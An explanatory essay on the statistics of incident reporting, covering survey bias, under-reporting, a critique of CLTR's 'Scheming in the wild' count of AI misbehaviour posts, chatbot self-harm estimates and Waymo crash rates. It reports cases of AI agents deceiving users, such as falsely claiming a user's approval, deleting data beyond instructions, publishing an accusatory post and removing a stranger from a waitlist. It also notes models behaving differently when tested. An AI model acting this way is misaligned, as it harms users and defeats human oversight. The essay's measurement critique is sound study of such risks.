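The Covid-19 vaccination campaign gave statisticians an unusual chance to compare very large surveys with official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose between January and May 2021 against data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

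Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest survey together. The Census Bureau ran the second, the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran the third, a much smaller online panel. The table gives the sample sizes and errors that Bradley and colleagues reported. The last two columns follow from the formulas above, using a true rate of 53%.

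| Survey | Answers | Error by May 2021 | Margin of error if the sample were random | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 0.2 points | 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 0.4 points | 13 people |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 3.1 points | 140 people |

According to an article from Harvard (2021), Delphi–Facebook, the survey with the largest error, estimated first-dose uptake at 70% at the end of May, while the CDC's figure was 53%. The smallest survey was also far off, but its wide margin of error at least gave readers reason to expect a large error.

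For the Delphi–Facebook survey, Facebook invited a random sample of its users every day, but only a small percentage took part, and they were not a random selection of those invited. A chatbot company that shows a feedback prompt to randomly chosen users has the same problem, because the users decide whether to answer.

A larger survey did worse in India too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated first-dose uptake by 37% on average, while one with 2,700 overstated it by 14%. The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark and found statistically significant errors in 29 of them, of which 24 were too high and five too low. Seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated vaccination, so a correction based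 on them would have made most of the later estimates worse.

### What a large biased sample can still do

The operators of the Delphi–Facebook survey accepted that it had overestimated vaccination but rejected the conclusion that it contained almost no information. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to a draft that had called the survey's 250,000 answers no more useful than 20 random ones. They pointed out that this comparison applies only to estimating a national level. The survey was meant to detect changes and compare places, and a sample of 20 people is too small to rank 50 states.

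Reinhart and Tibshirani therefore simulated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. For 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, the sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people. For some earlier weeks it would have needed over 70,000, and by the summer between 15,000 and 20,000. The survey thus ranked the states less accurately than a random sample of 250,000 would, but far more accurately than one of 20.

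They also showed that the correlation in Meng's identity can rise even when nobody's willingness to respond has changed. In their example, half the population responds to a survey at a rate of 2% and the other half at 0.5%. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the first. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true vaccination rate, so it is 18% when the true rate is 15% and 72% when the true rate is 60%. The error grows from 3 percentage points to 12 because vaccination has spread.

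An analyst who followed this survey over time would see vaccination rise when it really rose, but would overstate the increase by a fifth. That is accurate enough to detect a sudden change. User reports of AI incidents can be used the same way only while users' readiness to report stays constant.

They also object that Meng's identity assumes people answer correctly, as Meng says, whereas some respondents may have claimed a vaccination they never had. Axios–Ipsos also worded its question differently, so part of the gap between the surveys may have come from the wording. Bradley and colleagues measured the total error but could not be sure how much of it came from selection. User reports of AI incidents can also be inaccurate, so it is similarly hard to tell how much of their error comes from selection.

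### Why a plain count cannot separate harm from reporting

In the chatbot example, unharmed users also answered the prompt. People with no complaint almost never fill in a complaint form, so the share of harmed people among those who do is a poor estimate of the rate of harm. The analyst has a count of reported incidents and perhaps an exposure figure, and can't use them to separate the incident rate from the reporting probability, however many reports there are.

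Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* for reports of problems such as damaged street trees. They assumed that incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, so the number in any month follows a Poisson distribution. Residents report each problem at some average rate while it lasts. This reporting rate and the problem's duration together determine the probability that at least one report arrives before the problem is gone.

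If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution and each incident is reported independently with the same probability, the number of reported incidents also follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is the expected number of incidents multiplied by the reporting probability. The mean is a Poisson distribution's only parameter, so the probability of every possible count depends only on this product.

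Suppose one product causes an average of 1,000 incidents a month and users report 10% of them, while another causes 2,000 and users report 5%. Both average 100 reports a month. They also have the same chance of producing any given number of reports in a month. The chance is 4.0% for exactly 100 reports, for example, and 2.3% for exactly 110. Ten years of data would establish the average very precisely, but the analyst would still not know which product had caused more harm.

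*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that when a model tries to split reported counts into an incident rate and a reporting rate without further assumptions, a reporting rate of 100% always fits the data. This solution gives the lowest possible incident rate. A company that treats its complaint count as a count of incidents has chosen it, perhaps without noticing.

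More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. Changes in counts over time may not be enough to estimate the reporting rate. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) found that models of disease outbreaks with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series almost equally well. Adding information about users doesn't solve the problem either. If teenagers send twice as many reports per conversation as adults, the system may harm them more often, or they may be more willing to report. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that its model can't automatically identify whether such a characteristic affects the events or the reporting.

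A Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of plausible values and updates it with the data, also needs real information to start from. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) points out that treating every reporting probability between 0% and 100% as equally likely, combined with a standard uninformative assumption about the incident rate, makes the expected number of incidents infinite. This happens because a reporting probability close to zero implies a very large number of unreported incidents.

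The same limit applies to public posts about AI. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that seemed to deceive users or covertly pursue their own aims. It concludes that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can determine how much higher without AI developers' internal monitoring data. The claim that the rate is higher depends on most of the posts being accurate, but even if all of them were, the developers' data would still be needed to determine the size of the gap.

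An analyst needs more than a count of reports to separate the incident rate from the reporting probability. A random audit can measure the incident rate directly. Liu and colleagues used repeat reports of the same incident, which show how readily people report an incident that is known to have happened. The overlap between independent lists of incidents can indicate how many are missing from both. Without any of these, the analyst has to assume a reporting probability and defend it with outside evidence.

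## Turning raw reports into countable incidents

Before calculating an incident rate, analysts have to decide which reports describe the type of incident they are counting and which are duplicates. This takes seven steps: define the incident, screen out irrelevant reports, check the evidence, score each report, remove duplicates, check a sample by hand, and publish how many reports the earlier steps removed. A mistake at any step can add false incidents to the count or leave out real ones.

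The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, documented most of these steps in *Scheming in the wild*. Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched X for posts in which people showed an AI system deceiving its user or acting against instructions. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
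|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.49% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

A table like this shows which step's rules most affect the total. The scoring step rejected more than 99% of the posts that reached it, so a slightly stricter or looser standard could have changed the count greatly. CLTR also published its search terms, scoring prompt and rule for duplicates, so outsiders can examine each step. It did not publish how many high-scoring posts it excluded for describing experiments.

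### Defining the incident

Analysts should define what they are counting before they read the reports, because striking cases will otherwise tempt them to stretch the definition. The definition has to specify what counts as one incident. For example, the OECD's news monitor recorded an article about more than 300 incidents as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Adding up the monitor's entries would give those incidents the same weight as one car crash.

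The definition also has to set how broad the category is. CLTR defines "scheming" as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which are goals that differ from what the system's users or developers intend. The 698 incidents only have to be "scheming-related", a wider class that includes concealment without a misaligned goal, misaligned action without concealment, and other behaviour that might be a precursor. One of the 698 involves a script by the AI model Claude that deleted about ten times as many bookmarks as the user intended, which could easily be an ordinary bug.

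A wide definition helps researchers who are looking for early warnings, but readers may mistake the total for a count of something narrower. Bordoloi, in a critical article for the website Sify, argued that the paper relied on its language rather than its data. The criticism is fair when applied to the label. The paper's title refers to scheming, its main chart calls the same 698 cases "misalignment incidents", and by August newspapers were writing about "loss of control". Few people who read that AI systems had escaped human control would picture the example in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), in which a personal AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

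METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, used a narrower definition. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents and includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The two groups also searched differently, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Searching and screening

CLTR collected a post if it mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. Its keyword list had over 1,000 entries, from "exfiltrate" and "lie" to "yikes". This kind of search misses posts that describe a failure in other words, are in another language, or include neither an image nor a conversation link. The list also needs updating as companies release new products, and each added product name can raise the count even if nothing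 else has changed.

A fast, cheap language model then rated each post for signs of scheming, with instructions to include a post when in doubt. It makes sense to put a loose filter before a strict one, because the strict filter can remove posts the loose one wrongly kept but can't recover posts already discarded.

Even a loose filter can miss many incidents when it discards 3.2 million posts. If one in 10,000 of those posts described a credible incident, CLTR lost about 320 posts, compared with the 895 it kept. The paper reports no check of the discarded posts. Such a check takes a lot of reading. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen discarded posts and found no incidents, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 discarded posts described an incident, or fewer than about 3,200 posts in total. They can reduce the work by sampling most heavily from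 the posts that the filter came closest to keeping.

### Checking the evidence

To count a report as an incident, an analyst can accept the user's word, require a transcript, or require confirmation from someone else. Accepting the user's word lets in hoaxes and misunderstandings. Requiring a transcript excludes users whose employers forbid them to share one, and requiring confirmation would exclude most reports.

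CLTR required a transcript, either a screenshot or a link to the conversation on the AI company's own site. The researchers say users can't doctor the linked version. But many coding agents work outside chat sites, so the only record is often a screenshot, which people can fake or crop.

The scoring model applied the requirement inconsistently. Its prompt required a score of 0 for any post without a transcript, yet one incident listed in the paper, about an agent that published malicious software packages, came from a post containing only an email exchange. The researchers point out the exception and consider the emails authentic. They may well be right, but the case shows that a model may not follow a rule in its prompt.

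The incident with the highest score had much better support. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The maintainer gave his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which included no request for anything like this. CLTR investigated the background of only some incidents and suggests contacting the people who posted them if more certainty is needed. Its scoring model also recorded the type of evidence in each post, so breaking down the 698 incidents by evidence type would take little work.

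### Scoring

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 183,420 screened posts from 0 to 9. A score of 2 meant a claim without evidence, and 4 meant unusual behaviour that still had a plausible innocent explanation. A post scored 5 if it contained clear evidence and an ordinary error was the less likely explanation, even if the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Scores of 7 and above were for cases that would concern a sceptical expert. The model's instructions were to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

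The total depends heavily on the threshold of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30. CLTR published this breakdown, and anyone else who sets a threshold should publish theirs.

The scale also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A 5 can therefore mean good evidence of something trivial or patchy evidence of something serious, and these call for different responses. Separate scores avoid this ambiguity. METR, for example, rates how far each agent overstepped its task separately from how much it deceived anyone, and finds elements of both in 25 of its 44 cases.

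No scoring rule can fully separate a system that pursues its own goal from one that follows instructions badly. The researchers call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty with their data. They add that the more severe harms they found, such as deleted databases, are hard to attribute to strategic scheming and may be better explained by limited ability. The evidence for some incidents also comes from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which doesn't always reflect how it reached the answer.

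### Removing duplicates

A famous incident can produce more posts than a hundred obscure ones. In CLTR's data, 112 posts described the same incident, in which an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted a user's emails. A rule for duplicates that requires too close a match counts an incident like this many times, while one that accepts too loose a match merges separate incidents that resemble each other.

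CLTR worked from one- or two-sentence summaries that the scoring model had written for the 895 posts. Software compared the words and word pairs in each summary, giving rare ones more weight, and calculated a similarity between 0 and 1. It then grouped posts in three stages:

1. Posts went into the same group if their average similarity was at least 0.45. This produced 809 groups.
2. Two groups merged if they named the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", fell within 60 days of each other and had an average similarity of at least 0.15. This left 690.
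3. A review of every group with three or more posts split some groups and joined others, which brought the total to 698.

The review was necessary because merges can form chains. If a December post matches one from January, which matches one from March, the software groups all three even if the first and last have little in common. It had combined six separate cases in which Claude deleted different users' data, and the review split them up.

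The review also made mistakes. It split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although the paper describes one as "a later report" of a database deletion already in the group and another as a follow-up on a codebase wipe. Part of the reason given for the split was the 93 days between the first and last posts, but the review kept together 11 posts about a deleted home directory that spanned 90 days. The paper calls this stage manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for "manual review", so it is unclear how much of the work a person did.

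These mistakes hardly change a total of 698, but the Replit case also shows a problem with dating incidents by when people posted, as CLTR did. The first Replit post, from October 2025, describes what appears to be the same deletion that *Fortune* covered that July, in an article the paper cites. If so, the incident happened almost three months before the study period began. A monthly count should use the date of the event when it is known. Analysts should also keep a record of the duplicates they remove, since repeats can help to estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

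### Testing the classifier on a rare event

To choose a scoring model, the researchers selected 52 posts, some with examples of the behaviours they were looking for and some without. Two experts scored each post and discussed any on which they differed by more than two points. The average of their scores then became the reference score. Nine language models then scored every post three times.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

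kappa = 1 − observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of the nine, and its repeated scores were also the most consistent.

This is decent evidence that the model can rank posts roughly as experts do. It doesn't show that the model judges better than an expert, because an average of two people's scores contains less random error than either person's own scores, so it is easier to agree with. The 0.77 is also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the same 52 posts the researchers used to pick the best of nine models. Finally, kappa gives little weight to small differences. A disagreement between 4 and 5 counts only 1/81 as much as one between 0 and 9, even though the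 cutoff for counting a post as an incident falls between 4 and 5.

The number of false incidents depends on the *false-positive rate*, the share of posts without a real incident that score 5 or more. Almost all of the 183,420 screened posts contained no real incident, so even a tiny rate can produce many false ones.

| False-positive rate | False posts among the 895 | Share of the 895 |
|---|---|---|
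| 0.05% | 92 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 367 | 41% |
| 0.4% | 734 | 82% |

If the classifier wrongly accepted 0.49% of irrelevant posts, all 895 incidents in the dataset would be false positives, even though it would have correctly rejected about 99.5% of the irrelevant posts.

Removing duplicates can raise the proportion of false reports. A real incident sometimes goes viral, and its many posts are then reduced to one, whereas a misread joke usually appears in only one post. If the 367 false posts in the third row were all about different things, they would make up 53% of the 698 distinct incidents.

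A test on 52 posts is too small to show which row of this table applies. Even if none of the 52 had described an incident and the model had rejected them all, the false-positive rate could still have been as high as 5.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would require the model to reject about 1,500 non-incident posts without an error.

Checking the posts that the model accepted takes much less work. If experts examined a random 200 of the 895 accepted posts and upheld 160, they could estimate that 80% were valid, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. They would need a second sample, from posts that scored 3 or 4, to estimate how many real incidents the model had narrowly rejected.

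The sample has to be random. CLTR concentrated on reading high-scoring incidents and behaviours of special interest, which is a good way to find examples but can't show the overall error rate. The order in which people handle reports can also change later data. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a regulator with more reports than it could process. Handling the highest-priority risks first reduced serious harm more effectively, but it could neglect problems that ordinary users reported and discourage them from reporting again. A regulator that set aside some capacity for randomly chosen reports would at least see what it was neglecting.

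### What the method is good for

The researchers' case for their method doesn't depend on an exact total. Laboratory tests of scheming often use contrived situations, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Public transcripts show what happens in ordinary use. In one, Claude wrote a message approving a website's release, released the site, and then claimed the user had sent the approval. If that transcript is genuine, the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, even if many of the other 697 incidents are mistaken.

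The method can also be fast, since software can collect a post within minutes, while the EU AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident. It needs no cooperation from AI companies and finds technical failures that newspapers ignore. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents CLTR found for the same months. The researchers compare their data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators learn from those reports even though, as with the posts, nobody can verify every one.

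### The fivefold rise

CLTR counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. The researchers checked whether people had simply posted more about the subject. Screened posts rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Growth in discussion explains only part of the increase, because the number of incidents per 1,000 screened posts also rose, from 2.1 to 6.0, a factor of about 2.9.

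More people may have been using agents, which can delete a database, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. OpenClaw and several models built for coding and other long tasks were released during the study period. If three times as many people had given agents access to their files, and the agents behaved no worse than before, incidents would have roughly tripled. The number of screened posts would not have risen as much, because many of them concern ordinary chatbots.

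The models may also have behaved worse, which would matter most for safety, or people may have documented failures better. A post needed a transcript and fairly clear context to reach 5, so if users learned to include the whole exchange in their screenshots, more posts would have passed even if the agents behaved the same.

Finally, the classifier may have made more mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 only came out in February 2026, so CLTR must have used it to score the October posts retrospectively. A change of model during the study is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But the posts changed, and a model that classifies screenshots of chatbots well may misclassify those of a new agent.

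A constant false-positive rate can't explain the extra growth. At 0.2%, there would have been about 62 false positives in the first month and 107 in the last. Ignoring duplicates, that would leave 3 real incidents in the first month and 212 in the last, a seventyfold increase. False positives could have exaggerated the trend only if their rate rose over the period, and nobody has measured that rate for either month.

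These explanations can also combine. If the use of agents doubled, and better documentation and extra classifier errors each added 20%, the incident count would rise by a factor of 2.9 with no change in how the models behaved.

Chance variation from day to day is very unlikely to explain the rise in daily incidents. The researchers report a p-value of about 5 in a trillion, and the upward trend remained significant after they adjusted for the volume of discussion. But more use, worse behaviour, better screenshots and a less accurate classifier would all produce a real difference in the counts, so the statistical tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

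The researchers also write in their discussion that the rise could reflect wider deployment of agents or changes in reporting, and that their method can't reliably track how inclined models are to scheme. CLTR's publicity had a different emphasis. The part of its launch statement reproduced in SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents* calls the trend "striking" and links it to the release of more capable and more agentic models.

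CLTR has continued to count incidents, recording 158 in June and 306 in July, and its total had reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases.

The near-doubling in July followed a steep fall. June averaged 5.3 incidents a day, about half the March peak of 10.5 reported by Sina. July averaged 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 in the last month of the original study. The researchers estimated growth of 47% a month during that study, which would have led to about 60 incidents a day by July. It seems unlikely that AI agents became half as troublesome by June and twice as troublesome again in July, so at least part of the swing probably came from changes in how much people used agents, what they posted or how CLTR processed the posts. The monthly numbers of screened posts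 would help to show whether people posted less in June or posted as much but with fewer credible cases.

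## Adding exposure to get rates and trends

An incident rate is only meaningful if the incidents and the exposure cover the same systems, places and dates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided entries in the AI Incident Database by the miles that companies reported driving in autonomous mode in California, and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The entries come from several jurisdictions, so a crash in Arizona raises the rate although the exposure includes no Arizona miles. The rate also can't be compared directly with the paper's similar figure for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the entries include near misses and software faults that a human driver would never report to the police. The paper acknowledges both problems.

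### Stating the question

Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent such mismatches by putting every question in the same form, which they call SORT: among these *subjects* with this *opportunity* for harm, how many *risk events* occur in this *timeframe*? The subjects and the opportunity define the exposure, the risk events are what is counted, and the timeframe applies to both.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether companion chatbots are becoming more dangerous for teenagers. The analyst could ask how many US teenagers who use companion chatbots receive encouragement to harm themselves each year. The exposure is the number of teenage users, and the analyst has to leave out adult victims even if the news covers them more. A teenager who receives such encouragement in ten conversations counts once. If the analyst counts conversations instead of teenagers, the same person counts ten times,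 and the exposure has to be the number of conversations.

A very specific question may have almost no data. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenage suicides that a chatbot assisted. A database would contain few full matches but many partial ones, such as adult suicides and nonfatal attempts. They suggest that the analyst consider a wider question in such cases. If the count is widened to include adults, the exposure has to include adult users too.

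### Choosing a unit of exposure

| Unit | Where the figures come from | What the unit hides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Company announcements, surveys and estimates of web traffic | Heavy users have far more opportunities for harm than light users |
| Conversations | Company logs, or extrapolation from the number of users | One conversation may contain two messages and another thousands |
| Agent runs | Logs of AI companies and their customers | Runs differ in length and in what the agent has permission to do |
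| Miles | Operators' statements and, for tests in California, compulsory annual reports | Some roads are much more dangerous than others |

Whether a product seems to be getting safer can depend on the unit of exposure. If a chatbot's users double, each has three times as many conversations, and incidents quadruple, then incidents per user have doubled while incidents per conversation have fallen by a third. Both rates are correct, but the rate per user matters more to someone deciding whether to let a child use the product, and the rate per conversation matters more to an engineer checking whether the model has improved.

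Agent runs are a particularly unstable unit of exposure. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. If people gave agents correspondingly longer tasks, an agent that made mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work would make eight times as many per run. Hours of work or the number of actions would be a better denominator, but outsiders have even less information about those.

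When people cause harm deliberately, the analyst may have no usable denominator. For investment scams that use deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues would need the number of scam attempts that reach people, but no source records it. The number of American adults online, about 249 million, is readily available, but it has hardly changed since 2023, so dividing by it can't show whether scammers are trying more often. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left the question unclassified. Their general rule is to abstain when the plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree.

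### When a trend in reports reflects a trend in harm

For any two periods, the basic equation gives a simple rule for reported incidents per unit of exposure:

observed ratio = true ratio × ratio of reporting probabilities

If users report the same share of incidents in both periods, whether 5% or 0.5%, the last term is 1 and the observed ratio is correct. If the reporting probability changes, the observed ratio is wrong by the same factor. In the following invented example, a television documentary teaches users how to report a dangerous answer.

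| | March | April, after the documentary | April, if the company had also fixed half the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 100 | 50 |

In the second column, reports double although the chatbot is as dangerous as before. In the third, the company has halved the risk, but the number of reports stays the same.

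A low reporting probability can rise by a larger factor than a high one. One more report per twenty incidents doubles a probability of 5%, whereas a probability of 80% can rise by at most a quarter. Trends from compulsory reporting are therefore usually more reliable, as long as the reporting requirements stay the same. The rule also assumes that false reports have already been removed, since they add to the count instead of multiplying it.

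The reporting probability can also change when different organisations supply the data. Mengesha and colleagues examined annual data breach figures from the telecoms company Verizon. From one year to the next, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall to noise and to changes in who contributed data, and many entries did not include the firm's size. Neither the exposure nor the change in reporting probability is available for the 4.9-fold rise in scheming posts, so we cannot use the rule to calculate the true ratio.

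### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a response that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found no source that had counted either the conversations or the responses, so they constructed both figures:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between.
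2. They multiplied by the US share of users, about 18%, and divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. The result was 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. OpenAI had published this figure in October 2025 as the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
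4. They used OpenAI's scores for its models' responses to difficult conversations of this kind. They took 60% of responses to be undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

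Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, a combination Mengesha and colleagues call "Mitigating". If harm per conversation had risen along with exposure, they would have called it "Escalating". When exposure falls, they use "Receding" if harm per conversation also falls and "Concentrating" if it rises.

The number of harmful responses is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of undesirable responses. Dividing it by the number of conversations therefore gives back OpenAI's scores, averaged over the months of each year, and the 0.15% cancels out. So the conclusion that the average conversation became safer depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models and on the assumption that its competitors' models improved equally. If the competitors had not improved at all, there would have been about 5 million harmful responses in 2025, and the harmful share would have fallen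 much less, from 60% to a little over 40%.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the direction. OpenAI scored its models on *challenging* conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary use may well have been lower than 60%. A random audit of conversations could measure that share. The scores also begin with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so Mengesha and colleagues extended them back to January. They applied the 0.15% figure, published near the end of the period, to every week of both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots during the period, there were fewer relevant conversations in 2024 than estimated, and exposure grew more than threefold.

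Comparing whole years also hides a rise and fall within 2025. On the same assumptions, harmful responses rose from about 280,000 in January to over 600,000 in July, then fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same level as in January 2024, when chatbots had about a seventh as many US users. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their classification can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

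They gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, but this isn't the probability that harm per conversation fell. They treated each of the four totals as uncertain, by a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true number had a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. Harm per conversation clearly falls in about 82% of random draws and clearly rises in about 14%. Their formula subtracts the second figure from the first and divides only the difference, about 68%, among the four classes, with 9.8% going to "Escalating". The remaining 31.6% goes to "Unclassifiable".

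The factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements, and the weight depends heavily on them. With a factor of 1.5 for harm, "Mitigating" would get nearly 80%, and with a factor of 3 it would get just under 40%. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although one was calculated from the other. In reality, an error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out.

Incident reports supply only a lower bound in this calculation. A language model read the AI Incident Database, assigned each matching entry a minimum and maximum number of harmful events, and added these up. The entries for 2025 include the six cases of individual people, three safety tests in which researchers provoked harmful answers, and three composite entries based on general statements or surveys. Two of the composite entries inflated that year's total to between 10,014 and 110,025.

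One of those two entries is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. These users haven't necessarily received a harmful response, so the entry doesn't provide a true lower bound. It also seems to come from the same announcement as the 0.15% figure. Mengesha and colleagues note that the database agrees in direction with their main estimate, but this is weak support if both contain the same OpenAI figure.

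Without the composite entries and the tests, the count rises from 2 to 6 and the estimated number of conversations also triples, but there are too few cases to establish a trend. Even the inflated maximum of 110,025 is less than 3% of the 4 million in the main estimate, so the incident reports hardly affect the result.

### Self-driving cars

Companies that operate self-driving cars in the United States have to report crashes, and one of them also publishes its mileage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration introduced the reporting rule in 2021 and describes it in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The companies named in the order must report a crash if an automated driving system was active within the preceding 30 seconds and the crash caused certain kinds of damage or injury. They don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive them, so the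 agency publishes crash counts without adjusting for exposure. The agency also warns that a company may file several reports on one crash, and that early reports may be incomplete.

The files therefore need a lot of cleaning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 incidents, mostly by removing older versions of the same report, duplicates and events in car parks. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found 977 separate incidents. They kept 736 after removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. Three researchers read the descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these incidents to the police.

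Only Waymo, a robotaxi company, published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Its cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles without a driver. Smart Cities Dive puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

The judgement about police reports determines whether Waymo or human drivers look safer. Between 17% and 19% of Waymo's driverless incidents remained after this step, so there must have been about 350 before it, or 7 per million miles. Comparing that rate with the rate of police-reported human crashes would have made Waymo appear to crash about 70% more often than people.

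*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS)'s summary of its own study, breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because, according to Collision Repair Mag, it comes from about 555,000 miles, in which average human drivers would have had two or three crashes.

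### Human crashes that never reach the police

Teoh and colleagues made Waymo's crash total comparable to that of human drivers by removing minor crashes from it. Waymo's own researchers instead add unreported crashes to the human total. Waymo's regularly updated published comparison with human drivers on ordinary streets covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
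|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the human rate in the first row is the police-recorded rate divided by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Teoh and colleagues' method gave a similar figure for injury crashes, 81% fewer.

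Waymo makes no such correction for the other two rows, because no estimate exists of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If the police miss some of them, the true difference is larger than the table shows. For crashes that only damage property, the correction is large and uncertain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5, and as 69.7% in another, which would multiply it by 3.3.

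Both rates must also count the same thing. In 2022 US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts every crash that one of its own cars is in, so the right comparison is 3.3. If its cars crashed as often as everyone else's, comparing them with 1.9 would make them look almost 80% more dangerous. The comparison with 2.1 crashes per million miles at the start of this section has the same fault.

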